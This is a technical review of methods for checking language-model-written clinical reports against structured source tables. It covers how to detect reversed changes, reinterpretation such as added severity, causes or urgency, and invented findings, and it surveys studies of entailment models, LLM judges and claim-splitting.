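Researchers who generate reports on follow-up scans have built scores that check statements of change. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (Patel and Liu, 2026) introduces Rad-Δ, which labels each finding in a report as new, worsened, improved, stable or resolved, or gives it no change label. The score matches the findings in a generated report to those in a radiologist's report and compares the labels. A change that appears in only one of the reports scores zero.

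One study tested whether metrics could distinguish reports with wrong changes from reports with harmless rewording. One widely used metric, which compares the medical terms in two reports, scored the wrong report above a faithful paraphrase in more than 99% of comparisons. Rad-Δ did much better on errors made by a script, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a metric ranks a correct report above a faulty one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On errors written by a language model, which read more naturally, Rad-Δ reached only 0.56 to 0.66. People have checked Rad-Δ's labels for chest X-rays but not for brain scans.

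Maeng, Kang and Suk (2026), in *STRIVE*, use a two-level score for chest X-ray reports. The coarse level accepts any label with the right direction of change, so "new" can stand for "increased". The fine level requires the exact label. When they removed the part of their system that determines changes, the coarse score fell from 0.394 to 0.148, while a common measure of clinical errors fell only from 0.342 to 0.337.

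A clinic that works from a table can apply the same idea more simply. Both imaging metrics have to extract the correct changes from a radiologist's prose, which can introduce errors. With a source table, code calculates the correct direction for every row, and only the generated report needs reading. Counting reversed changes separately from missing ones is also useful, because a doctor can notice that a change is missing but has no reason to doubt a report that confidently states the wrong direction. The faulty report about the example patient correctly states the fall in the MMSE score but omits the unchanged CDR and the losses in both hippocampi, so it correctly covers one of four rows and has no reversals. Adding "The left hippocampus grew" would leave that coverage at one in four but introduce a reversal, which would make the report considerably more dangerous.

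## Detecting reinterpretation of the measurements

The sentence "The left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL at the second visit, showing marked atrophy due to Alzheimer's disease" passes every check on its number because the volume, side and visit all match the table. The error is in the words after the comma, which interpret the measurement. A program can find this error only if the clinic has decided which words go with which values.

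### Five ways to go beyond a number

A reinterpretation can add a category, a severity, a degree of certainty, a cause or a level of urgency. The sentences below are all based on the example patient's second z-score for the left hippocampus, −1.6.

| Added | Example | When a report may include it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "The left hippocampal volume was abnormal." | A written rule states a cut-off and a reference group, and the value is past the cut-off |
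| Severity | "The left hippocampal volume was markedly low." | The rule has a separate cut-off for "markedly" |
| Certainty | "The scan confirms hippocampal atrophy." | The table contains that conclusion, stated just as firmly |
| Cause | "The low volume is due to Alzheimer's disease." | The table contains a clinician's judgement that the disease explains the volume |
| Urgency | "She needs an urgent referral." | A written rule links this value to an action and a deadline |

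No cut-off can justify naming a cause, because the same volume occurs in people with different diseases and in people with none. Language models are also weak at inferring causes. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) covered eight common blood tests and found the models unstable when they had to separate several interacting causes.

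*ReEvalMed* (2025), which compares automatic scores for medical reports with clinical judgement, notes that severity often guides the choice of treatment, so a wrong severity can change a patient's care. It treats a swap of "less severe" for "slightly improved" as harmless, since both describe an improvement. Errors can also make a finding sound too mild. A checker that looks only for alarming words will miss phrases such as "only slightly low" and "reassuringly stable", which need a rule just as much as "marked" does.

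### What models tend to add

The kind of reinterpretation depends heavily on the task. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models explain unusual days in college students' sensor data, such as a night of poor sleep. The data showed what had changed but rarely why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 14,922 explanations for 16 kinds of overreach. With a plain prompt, the average explanation contained 30 to 39% of the kinds that concern causes, depending on the dataset, and 23 to 26% of those that concern certainty. The models often described the day correctly but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

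Unsupported causal claims were rare among the errors in another study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen recent models answer questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. For 3,145 claims, the quotations gave only partial support or none. Only 12 of these turned an association into a cause. Another 293 strengthened a recommendation, for example from "should" to "must", and 115 extended a recommendation to more people. The remaining 2,725 added detail that the quotation lacked, but a model later found support for 2,453 of them elsewhere in the guideline text.

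The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The plain prompt in the sensor study asked what may have caused the unusual day, so the models supplied a cause. A clinic that asks a model to "explain" a table, or to end with an "impression", makes a similar request.

Stricter instructions help some models more than others. Zhu and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the models to keep to the listed evidence and separate observation from inference. The average share of the 16 kinds of overreach present fell from 14–17% to 8–10%. The drop was about 60% for GPT-5-nano but only 6 to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the researchers independently read 100 explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether the explanation contained any overreach, so people find this hard to judge too. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge model.

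### Why "abnormal" needs a cut-off

The example patient's z-score of −1.6, just above the 5th percentile, is abnormal if the clinic's cut-off is −1.5 but not if it is −2.0. Both cut-offs are defensible. About 7% of the healthy reference group fall below −1.5 and about 2% below −2.0, so the −1.5 cut-off raises more false alarms but misses less disease.

Published sources don't settle the question. Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative MRI in Neuroimaging*, give −1.5 as the typical limit for an abnormal volume, but they list the lack of clinically validated cut-offs among the barriers to routine use. Quantib ND, the commercial program in *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia*, marks a volume as pathological below the 5th percentile, and the example patient is just above that limit. Jiang and colleagues took their −1.5 limit for "severe atrophy" from the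 criteria for diagnosing mild cognitive impairment. Their "mild atrophy" begins at −0.5, and about 31% of a healthy group would fall below that.

Psychologists have argued about such words for decades. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *A Summary of the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology Recommendations* (2024) describes a survey in which 110 neuropsychologists labeled each of 12 memory scores. They used an average of 14 different labels per score and disagreed most about the lowest scores. In response, the academy recommended seven fixed labels that depend only on how rare a score is.

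*L'interprétation et la communication des scores en neuropsychologie* (Willems, Slama and colleagues, 2025), a French-language consensus, reports that clinicians in France, Belgium and French-speaking Switzerland often set the lower limit of the norm at the 5th percentile, while those in German- and English-speaking countries use the 16th. The same score can therefore be outside the norm in Zurich and inside it in Geneva. The consensus jury, which included two former patients, chose three labels: an infrequent low score, a frequent score and an infrequent high score. The patients found an intermediate category ambiguous.

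| Rule | Made for | Description of a z-score of −1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Brain volumes | Severe atrophy |
| Saltarelli and colleagues | Brain volumes | Abnormal |
| Quantib ND | Brain volumes | Not pathological |
| American neuropsychology academy | Test scores | Below average |
| Swiss neuropsychology association | Test scores | At the lower limit of the norm |
| Willems and colleagues | Test scores | Frequent score |

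A model's training data probably includes reports that follow each of these conventions and many that follow none. If the prompt doesn't specify a convention, readers can infer little about the patient from the model's choice of word.

#### Values close to the line

When a report uses a cut-off, a small difference in a measurement can change the word used to describe it. With a standard deviation of 0.35 mL, another 0.035 mL of volume, about 1% of her hippocampus, would move the example patient from −1.6 to −1.5.

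Jiang and colleagues handled this by giving partial credit for the neighbouring label when a z-score was within 0.25 of a boundary, so "mild atrophy" would get partial credit for −1.6. This allowance makes sense for training a model that estimates atrophy from a scan. A report checker doesn't need it, because the z-score is already in the table and the rule gives exactly one word. Printing the z-score and the cut-off next to the word would protect the reader better.

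Code should also apply the cut-off before rounding, because a printed −1.6 can represent any value between −1.55 and −1.65, and so can fall on either side of the 5th percentile.

#### Many measurements

The more values a clinic tests, the more of them will look abnormal by chance. Willems and colleagues calculate that a healthy person who takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% cut-off, has a 40% chance of at least one abnormal score. Zamai and colleagues measured 132 brain structures, and a healthy person would have six or seven of these below the 5th percentile on average. A summary that listed each of them as abnormal would follow the rule but would suggest widespread disease. Willems and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off when there are many scores and the clinician doesn't already expect particular ones to be low.

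### A table of permitted words

According to the American academy's recommendations, only an ability can be impaired, not a score. This principle is useful well beyond psychology. A label should describe where the value lies in the reference group and leave the clinician to judge the health of the organ or function. The rules below follow this principle and assume that the clinic has chosen cut-offs of −1.5 and −2.0 and uses cognitively normal women of the patient's age and head size as the reference group.

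| Row in the source table | Value | Permitted words |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal z-score | Above −1.5 | "within the clinic's expected range" |
| Hippocampal z-score | −1.5 or lower, but above −2.0 | "below the clinic's expected range" |
| Hippocampal z-score | −2.0 or lower | "far below the clinic's expected range" |
| Change in hippocampal volume | Negative | "lower", "fell" or "lost", with the amount |
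| MMSE and CDR | Any | The score only |
| Reliable change in MMSE | Not shown | "within the range expected from measurement error" |
| Any row | "Not done" or "not calculated" | The same words |

No row permits "atrophy", "impaired", "confirms", "due to" or "urgent". The MMSE and CDR rows are strict because the clinic in this example hasn't agreed on any labels for them. The academy's labels wouldn't fit the CDR anyway, since they cover tests of ability, not rating scales.

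Under these rules, the left hippocampus is within the expected range at the first visit and below it at the second. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader could take the change from "within" to "below" as a sudden drop when the volume fell by only 0.15 mL. This is another reason to keep the numbers in the sentence.

Before the model writes the report, code can look up the permitted words and add them to the source table as a separate row, with the cut-off and reference group in the note. The model then only has to copy the words, as it would any other value.

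### Comparing the report with the rules

The checker first finds every word that judges a measurement. It then binds each word to a row in the same way as it binds a number, and looks up whether the rules permit that word for that value. Consider this sentence:

> At the second visit the left hippocampus was markedly small (z-score −1.6), which may reflect early Alzheimer's disease and warrants urgent referral.

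| Words in the report | Kind | What the table and rules contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "markedly small" | Severity | "below the clinic's expected range" | Reinterpretation |
| "may reflect early Alzheimer's disease" | Cause | No cause in any row | Reinterpretation |
| "warrants urgent referral" | Urgency | No rule for referral | Reinterpretation |

The checker can offer a replacement for "markedly small" because the rule supplies one. It has no replacement for the other two phrases, so a person has to delete them or take responsibility for them.

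A list of forbidden words will always have gaps. If it contains "marked", the model can still write "striking", "considerable" or "notable". Willems and colleagues observe that human neuropsychologists also vary their terms within a report, apparently to avoid monotony. Listing the permitted words and flagging any other adjective or adverb attached to a measurement is safer. This will produce some false alarms, but they take little time to dismiss in a short report. Detecting claims about causes requires an additional search for connecting phrases such as "secondary to", "consistent with" and "explained by". A language model can help to find unusual wording, while the rule table determines whether the wording is allowed.

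#### Hedges

A checker should compare words like "may" and "possibly" in the report with those in the table, to find both hedges that the model removed and hedges that it added. If a radiologist's entry in the table reads "possible small infarct", then "a small infarct" is too certain and "no infarct" contradicts the entry. A report that the hippocampus "may have measured 2.95 mL" is also wrong, because the table gives that volume without a hedge.

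The checker in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) has a useful design for detecting reinterpretation. Given a claim and a radiology report, it answers separate questions about whether the claim is hedged, whether the report is hedged about the same finding, and whether either denies the finding. It also has a distinct label for a finding with the wrong severity. A clinic that uses a single "supported or not" question can't tell whether the error is in the hedging, the denial or the severity.

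Hedging an unsupported cause doesn't make it supported. The example patient's table provides no more reason to write "may reflect early Alzheimer's disease" than to mention depression. As Zhu and colleagues write, "hedging is not equivalent to grounding." Their stricter prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfident language.

### Categories computed before the model writes

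*Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease* used most of these precautions and still got mediocre scores. For each person, code calculated z-scores for six measurements of the retinal blood vessels. It labelled a measurement "below the cohort mean" if its z-score was under −0.5, "above" if it was over 0.5, and "near" otherwise. It also labelled the whole profile as consistently low, consistently high or near, or mixed. GPT, Gemini and Llama then wrote the reports. The researchers prohibited words such as "healthy", "normal" and "AD-like", and instructed the models in the prompt never to recompute a value.

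A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well each report agreed with the measurements. The mean scores of the three models ranged from 3.11 to 3.56. Their scores for diagnostic caution ranged from 3.33 to 3.56.

These figures come from only nine people. If each model wrote one report per person, the best and worst models were four points apart over all nine reports combined. The grounding score combines numerical accuracy, the direction of each measurement and the overall pattern, so a low score could mean a miscopied number or a wrong interpretation. Nobody compared the judge's scores with a person's. The study also had no version without the computed labels, so it can't show whether they helped.

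Two design choices may have made the reports worse. The nine people served as their own reference group, so "below the cohort mean" describes only a person's position among nine. The prompt also required the models to write "AD-consistent vascular phenotype" and never "suggestive of AD". Most readers would take the two phrases to mean nearly the same thing, and the dataset doesn't record who had Alzheimer's disease. If a rule requires a reinterpretation, a checker that enforces the rule will not flag it.

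### Ayadi and colleagues: 4,500 health summaries

The most detailed measurements of reinterpretation in text written from structured records come from menstrual health. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, wrote a program that generated 500 single-day records with the cycle phase, sleep, heart rate, temperature trend and symptoms. They matched the cycle lengths to population data but chose their own figures for how the other measurements relate to one another, guided by published physiology. The program then hid some fields to imitate people who track only part of their data. Each record also had a score for how much confidence its data supported.

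GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini each summarised every record for the patient under three conditions, which gave 4,500 summaries. The plain prompt asked for a friendly summary in simple language. The constrained prompt told the model to keep to the record, hedge when confidence was low, suggest no diagnosis, keep qualifiers, and avoid causing panic or giving false reassurance. The third condition added everyday definitions of medical terms, which software retrieved from a collection of more than 50,000.

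#### The five metrics

- **Unsupported claims.** Each summary comes with a list of its atomic claims. A small model trained to recognise entailment compares each claim with the record. The score is the share of claims that it doesn't label as entailed:

$$M_{\text{faith}} = \frac{\text{claims not entailed by the source}}{\text{all claims}}$$

- **Lost uncertainty.** This metric looks only at records with a missing field or a confidence score below 0.60. It takes the claims that contain words such as "phase", "trend" or "normal" and counts the share with no hedge such as "may" or "likely".
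- **Diagnostic overreach.** Software looks for names of diseases and ignores any that the summary denies. A summary scores 1 if it names a disease that isn't in the record, and 0 otherwise.
- **Omission.** The entailment model works in reverse and tests whether the summary entails each important field in the record. The score is the share of filled fields that it doesn't.
- **Urgency.** Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the tone from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming). This metric has no correct value, because the judge doesn't consider whether the tone suits the record.

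#### Results

| Average over the three models | Plain prompt | Constrained | Constrained, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Lost uncertainty | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.248 |
| Diagnostic overreach, corrected | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Omission | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Urgency of tone | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.186 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
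| Medical terms per summary | 19.8 | 28.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.242 to 0.178, a reduction of about a quarter. Most of the reduction came from the instructions alone, which lowered the rate to 0.188. The test was easier to pass in the third condition, where a claim also counted as supported if it followed from a retrieved definition, so the last drop, from 0.188 to 0.178, is not a like-for-like comparison. The extra rule is fair for sentences that explain what heart rate variability is.

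Even in the best condition, more than one claim in six lacked support. The metric doesn't show how many of these unsupported claims matter. GPT-4o's plain summary of one record described nearly eight hours of sleep as "great", which is harmless. In its constrained summary of the same record, GPT-4o inferred from a normal-looking heart rate that the body "is maintaining balance", although the prompt allowed only claims the record directly supported.

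By the study's definition, all three models preserved uncertainty better with each added control. But that definition rewards hedge words wherever confidence is low or a field is missing, so a summary could improve its score by hedging a trend that the record states outright. For a brain report, it would be better to score each hedge against the certainty of the row it describes.

The constraints made the summaries harder to read, raising them from roughly a ninth-grade to an eleventh-grade reading level and adding many more medical terms. GPT-4o's summary of one record grew from 92 words to 191. The harder reading matters less for a doctor than for a patient, but a longer report also gives the doctor more to check. With the constraints, omissions fell from 0.219 to 0.130 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.264 to 0.286 for Phi-4-mini, perhaps because Phi-4-mini explained values without restating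 them.

#### The pregnancy mentions

The software initially flagged diagnostic overreach much more often with the controls, mostly because it counted "pregnancy" and "ectopic pregnancy" as diagnoses. When the researchers read the flagged summaries, they found that nearly all of them mentioned these terms as general information while explaining ovulation or the fertile window. After the researchers excluded the two terms, the software flagged at most 0.6% of any model's summaries (3 of 500) in any condition.

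The correction is reasonable for pregnancy. But ectopic pregnancy is a medical emergency, and a summary that wrongly warned a patient about it would no longer be counted as an error. A clinic with the same problem should keep the term on the list and have the checker test whether the sentence is about this patient. Otherwise, a brain report that explains what Alzheimer's disease is would raise a false alarm, or the clinic would have to stop checking for the most important diagnosis.

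No human validated any of the five metrics. Ayadi and colleagues describe them as proxies for agreement with the record, not measures of clinical safety. The three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The comparison between prompts is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### Who should interpret the numbers

Jiang and colleagues argue that a radiology report's clinical value comes from its reasoning as well as its conclusion. A general practitioner who reads "z-score −1.6" may not know whether to worry, and a report that doesn't explain the number leaves the hardest part of the work to the reader least trained to do it. Willems and colleagues cite studies in which care teams found neuropsychological reports valuable for planning but hard to read. By this argument, a report that is faithful to the measurements but doesn't interpret them only restates the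 table.

The opposing argument is that interpretation needs information missing from the table. Willems and colleagues hold that a score has no clinical meaning on its own. A score inside the norm may reflect a serious decline in someone who used to score very highly, and a low score may be unimportant if the person was tired or anxious. They therefore reserve words such as "pathological" for the conclusion, after the clinician has considered the history, the observations and all the tests together. A model that sees only the table can imitate such a conclusion but can't base it on the history or the observations.

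Both sides want the finished report to contain an interpretation but disagree about who should supply it. Rules can supply categories and severities, because the same value should get the same word for every patient. Causes and urgency depend on the individual patient, so the case for having a clinician supply them is much stronger. A model could draft these too, but the source table would be of little help in checking the draft.

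Evidence from brain measurements might shift this balance, but little exists yet. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Neurological Imaging Interpretation*, Gupta and Thaker plan to give GPT, Claude and Gemini structured lesion data from 75 people with multiple sclerosis and ask the models whether each pattern is typical of the disease. They have not announced any results.

For the example patient, the rules would produce a sentence such as "At the second visit the left hippocampal z-score was −1.6, below the clinic's expected range (cut-off −1.5, compared with cognitively normal women of her age and head size)." A clinician who has seen her scan and spoken to her family can then add, under their own name, what they think is causing the low score and how soon she should come back.

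## Detecting findings and diagnoses that the table does not support

A rule can check the phrase "markedly small" against the recorded z-score. But if a report says "Amyloid PET was negative" and the table has no amyloid PET result, a number check and a list of permitted words can both miss the unsupported finding. To find such sentences, a checker has to compare every statement about the patient with the whole table.

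The usual method starts by splitting the report into atomic claims. For each claim, a model or program finds the cells that bear on it and chooses a label:

- supported, if the table and the clinic's rules together entail the claim
- contradicted, if the claim can't be true when the table is
- not addressed, if the table neither entails the claim nor rules it out

### Labelling the faulty report

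Suppose the clinic has added rows for the example patient's age and sex. Her faulty report then splits into twelve claims.

| Claim | Relevant rows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was 74 at the first visit | Age | Supported |
| She is a woman | Sex | Supported |
| She had two visits | 1, 2 | Supported |
| The visits were 24 months apart | 3 | Supported |
| Her MMSE score was 27 at the first visit | 1 | Supported |
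| Her MMSE score was 25 at the second visit | 2 | Supported |
| Her left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL at the first visit | 7 | Contradicted |
| Her left hippocampus showed atrophy at the first visit | 7, 10 | Not addressed |
| That atrophy of the left hippocampus was marked | 7, 10 | Not addressed |
| Her amyloid PET was negative | 16 | Contradicted |
| She has early Alzheimer's disease | None | Not addressed |
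| Her measurements indicate that disease | None | Not addressed |

The label doesn't identify the kind of error the model made. The table contradicts both the misplaced volume and the PET result. A reviewer can replace the volume with the correct one, but the model invented the "negative" result, because no PET result exists. "Not addressed" also covers different kinds of error. It applies to the unsupported atrophy here and would apply to an invented stroke, because the table has no row for strokes.

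A checker can safely label a claim "not addressed" only after looking at every row, which is easy with a table this short. Systems that check text against years of hospital notes have to search for relevant passages first, and a failed search looks the same as missing support.

### Splitting the report

The score for the same report depends on how a program splits the text. In the table above, 6 of 12 claims fail, or 50%. If the program keeps the whole first sentence as one claim and both MMSE scores as another, 6 of 8 fail, or 75%. If it labels whole sentences, 3 of 5 fail, or 60%.

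In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three American hospital systems into claims. Some models produced 2.6 times as many claims per sentence as others, but the models with more claims did not necessarily cover the notes better. Smaller open models often left out important details or invented some, and occasionally repeated themselves endlessly.

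Munnangi and colleagues measured the quality of a split with two scores:

$$\text{fact precision} = \frac{\text{claims that the original text entails}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that the claims together entail}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

They also used a weighted version of recall that gives more weight to sentences with more facts. A clinic can calculate these scores from the report alone, before comparing it with the table. If the splitter shortens "At the first visit the left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL" to "The left hippocampus measured 2.95 mL", recall falls because the claims no longer entail the sentence. The shortened claim would also match the second visit's measurement, so the comparison with the table would miss the error.

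Splitting can also create false claims. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then the conditions they had ruled out. The splitter paired items from the two lists and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which the paper calls nonsensical. Another reason to ask the writing model for short sentences with one subject and one finding is that they make such mistakes less likely.

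A clinic comparing prompts or models should use the same splitter to divide all the reports into claims, and give the number of unsupported claims per report as well as the percentage. In the example, both ways of splitting produce six unsupported claims but different percentages.

### Rules for missing data and normal findings

A stroke may be missing from a clinical table because the patient never had one or because nobody asked. People often treat a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. The checker therefore needs a separate rule for each way information can be missing.

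| In the table | What the report may state | What the checker should reject |
|---|---|---|
| "Not done" | "Amyloid PET was not done." | Any result, and "no evidence of amyloid" |
| "Result pending" | "The amyloid PET result is pending." | Any result, and "not done" |
| "Scan failed" | "The second MRI failed, so no volume is available." | Any volume, and "unchanged" |
| "Not calculated" | "The z-score was not calculated." | A z-score taken from the other side |
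| A recorded normal finding | The same finding with the same scope | A broader one, such as "normal examination" |
| No row | Nothing | Any statement, including "not done" |

A general test of entailment isn't enough, because it could accept "no evidence of amyloid" for a patient whom nobody has scanned. The phrase is literally true, but a doctor would take it to mean that a scan was negative. Under the last row of the table, even "not done" is unsupported if the patient's measurements don't mention amyloid PET, because another hospital may have done the scan.

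Ordinary code can enforce most of these rules. It looks for any sentence that mentions a test with a missing result and accepts only the permitted wording. The clinic has to list the other names for each test, because a search for "amyloid PET" will miss "florbetapir scan".

Normal findings need the same treatment because models readily add them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, had GPT-4o generate roughly 100,000 short reports from the labels attached to recordings of coughs, breathing and heart sounds, to train a model that interprets such sounds. For one cough recording, the labels described a healthy 15-year-old boy with no respiratory condition, fever or muscle pain. GPT-4o wrote that clear breath sounds "are heard bilaterally without wheezes, crackles, or rhonchi", although the labels contained no chest examination. For a heart recording labelled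 only as normal and clean, it reported a regular rhythm and "no audible murmurs, rubs, or gallops".

Unsupported sentences such as "There was no murmur" are hard to notice because they are probably true of most healthy people. They also imply that someone listened for the sound, so a doctor who reads them has less reason to listen for it. A report should therefore include a normal finding only if the table has a cell for that finding.

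### VeriFact

Chung and colleagues tested claim labelling on the records of 100 patients from an American hospital. They took two summaries of each patient's stay, one written by the hospital's doctors and one by Llama 3.1 70B, and used the same model to split both into claims. For each claim, the system searched the patient's other notes for relevant statements, up to 50 in the best versions, and the model then labelled the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

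Three clinicians independently labelled each statement, and the majority decided the label. If all three disagreed, more doctors joined until they settled on one. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final dataset of 13,070 labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*.

| Model-written summaries, split into | Agreement among clinicians | Best agreement between VeriFact and the final labels |
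|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because a majority vote removes some of the random mistakes that lower agreement between individuals. The higher figure for whole sentences isn't a reason to stop splitting them, because a sentence gets only one label even if half of it is wrong, and the clinicians agreed less often about sentences.

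A more serious limitation for detecting invented statements is that most of the model's statements were supported, so a system can agree with the clinicians most of the time and still miss many of the statements that weren't. One of the best versions of VeriFact never labelled a sentence from a model-written summary as "not addressed". VeriFact also mixed up the two negative labels. In a printed example, it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy "not supported" and vomiting "not addressed", although it explained both labels by saying that the notes didn't mention the condition.

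The clinicians also had trouble here, with agreement of only 31 to 34% where at least one of them chose "not supported". The definitions probably contributed, because "not supported" covered contradictions, partial support and lack of support, while "not addressed" meant that the notes didn't mention the claim. With a source table, the labels are easier to separate if the checker must name a conflicting cell before choosing "contradicted".

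Agreement was lower for summaries written by doctors, at about 79% even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. The doctors knew things from the bedside and from notes that the dataset lacks. Similarly, when a clinician in a memory clinic adds something the patient's daughter said, the checker will correctly flag it because it isn't in the table.

### How other detectors go wrong

#### Entailment models

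Small entailment models, like the one that Ayadi and colleagues used, can run on an ordinary computer. They usually output "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral", which correspond to the three labels.

One such model failed to detect unsupported claims in a test reported in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026). Three language models used the fields of a public register to write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials. The entailment model scored every sentence against the trial's record, and one person rated 51 of the summaries by hand. The correlation between the average entailment score and the human rating for unsupported claims was −0.06, effectively zero.

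Williams argues that a plausible invention can get a normal score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a working entailment model should label such a sentence neutral, so that can't fully explain the score. Average entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, depending on which model wrote the summary, so most sentences scored low, good or bad. The entailment model had to check each sentence, which often contained several facts, against an entire trial record. Checking one atomic claim against one or two rows would be much easier, though this study didn't test that. Munnangi and colleagues also found that RoBERTa, an older entailment model, was consistently worse than large models such as GPT-4o on clinical notes.

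#### Recognisers of disease names

A recogniser of disease names would flag "Alzheimer's disease" in the faulty report because no row contains it. It would miss the PET result, which names no disease. Its false alarms come from words taken out of context, like the mentions of pregnancy in Ayadi and colleagues' health summaries. Crude text matching also causes false alarms. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026), a study of letters to insurers, reports an alarm for citalopram, a drug the patient had never taken. The program had found the name inside "escitalopram", which was in the patient's data.

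Comparing lists of medical terms doesn't work well as an overall score. Munnangi and colleagues tried one such metric, RadGraph F1, and found that it didn't correlate well with experts' judgements. A term recogniser is still useful for flagging the few diagnoses that a memory clinic would least want a model to invent.

#### Logical matching

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that doesn't use a generative model. It splits each claim into four fields: the thing described, its attribute, the value and the time. It then finds the most similar statement in the patient's record and applies fixed tests to the pair. The tests check for a denial in only one of the two statements, different numbers or units, events in the wrong order, and states that can't occur together,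 such as being on a ventilator and breathing room air. Another rule checks that certain facts appear together, such as pneumonia and antibiotics.

The researchers tested it on 3,786 claims from 104 hospital discharge summaries. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Checker accepted the claim | Checker rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported claims | 288 | 656 |

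The paper's precision of 0.890 and recall of 0.823 measure how well the checker recognises supported claims. A clinic looking for errors needs to know how well it detects unsupported ones. The checker caught 656 of 944 unsupported claims (69%), and 43% of the claims it rejected were supported.

Its great advantage is that a person can see which test failed. It is weaker at catching invented findings, because the matching step returns the nearest statement in the record even when nothing there corresponds to the finding. For the example patient's invented PET result, that statement would be "Amyloid PET: not done". If the list of denials included both "not" and "negative", the checker could count the two as agreeing.

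#### LLM judges

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge. The system arranges a patient's records as a network of linked facts, retrieves the part relevant to each sentence of a discharge summary, and grades the evidence as explicit support (E1), indirect support (E2), no support (E3) or contradiction (E4). The judge was Qwen3-14B, which they had trained further for this task.

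To test the judge, they had another model plant errors in the summaries of 50 patients, 1,103 sentences in all. The judge found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.831. For planted inventions, the F1 score was only 0.111. The score for every error type was well below the overall score, so the per-type scores apparently required the judge to name the right type as well as raise an alarm. The judge may therefore have flagged some inventions as another type of error. Its training data also included few inventions, only 188 of roughly 4,000 examples labeled by error type.

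The judge then checked summaries with no planted errors, which Meditron-7B, an older medical model, had written for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of those as inventions. No doctor checked the flags, so 29% isn't a reliable error rate. But if the proportions are roughly right, most of Meditron-7B's errors were inventions, unlike the planted errors, which were mostly contradictions. A clinic that tests its own checker should therefore plant many inventions, including invented normal findings.

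In one case, the judge also missed the word "severe", which the planting model had added to the description of a patient's chest pain. In another, it wrongly flagged an intravenous infusion that the discharge instructions implied but no procedure record listed.

| Detector | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A plausible addition to a long record | A true sentence that combines several facts |
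| Recogniser of disease names | An invented test result | A disease mentioned as general information |
| Logical matching | An invention that resembles a real entry | A correct paraphrase that it can't match |
| LLM judge | An added word such as "severe" | A fact that the record only implies |

The main advantage of a short source table over a hospital record is that someone can list everything in it, which allows a simpler check than the methods above. The example patient's table covers the MMSE, the CDR, two hippocampi and one PET scan. Code can flag every sentence about the patient that mentions any other test, organ, symptom or disease, without checking whether the sentence is true. An LLM judge with the whole table can then label the remaining claims. None of these studies tested this combination.

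### How often models add unsupported content

Three of the studies also looked at text that models wrote from structured input, with very different results.

| | Wang and colleagues | Awan and Raza | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Reports on heart, lung and cough recordings | Letters asking an insurer to approve a treatment | Summaries of trial results |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
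| Input | A few labels per recording | A complete invented case | Seven fields from a trial register |
| Close human review | 50 reports, one lung specialist | 5 of 135 letters | 51 summaries, one annotator |
| Result | Unsupported detail in 6 reports (12%) | No confirmed invention | Unsupported claims the worst of six ratings, averaging 1.55 out of 3 |

An average of 1.55 is poor on a scale from 1, a clear violation, to 3, full agreement with the record. At least 23 of the 51 summaries must have scored 1 to produce that average.

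The instructions can't explain these differences. Wang and colleagues told the models to use only the information provided, as did Williams, who also asked them to acknowledge missing data. The prompt for the insurance letters, as Awan and Raza describe it, had no such restriction, yet those letters had the best result.

The amount of input is a more likely cause. The invented cases included each patient's diagnosis, earlier treatments, doses and outcomes, so the models had plenty to write about. But some recordings had only two or three labels, and the prompt still asked for two or three lines "covering all clinically relevant information". A model can hardly fill three lines from "Diagnosis: Normal" without adding something. Clinics should therefore allow short reports for short tables, and avoid fixed headings or word counts that the data can't fill.

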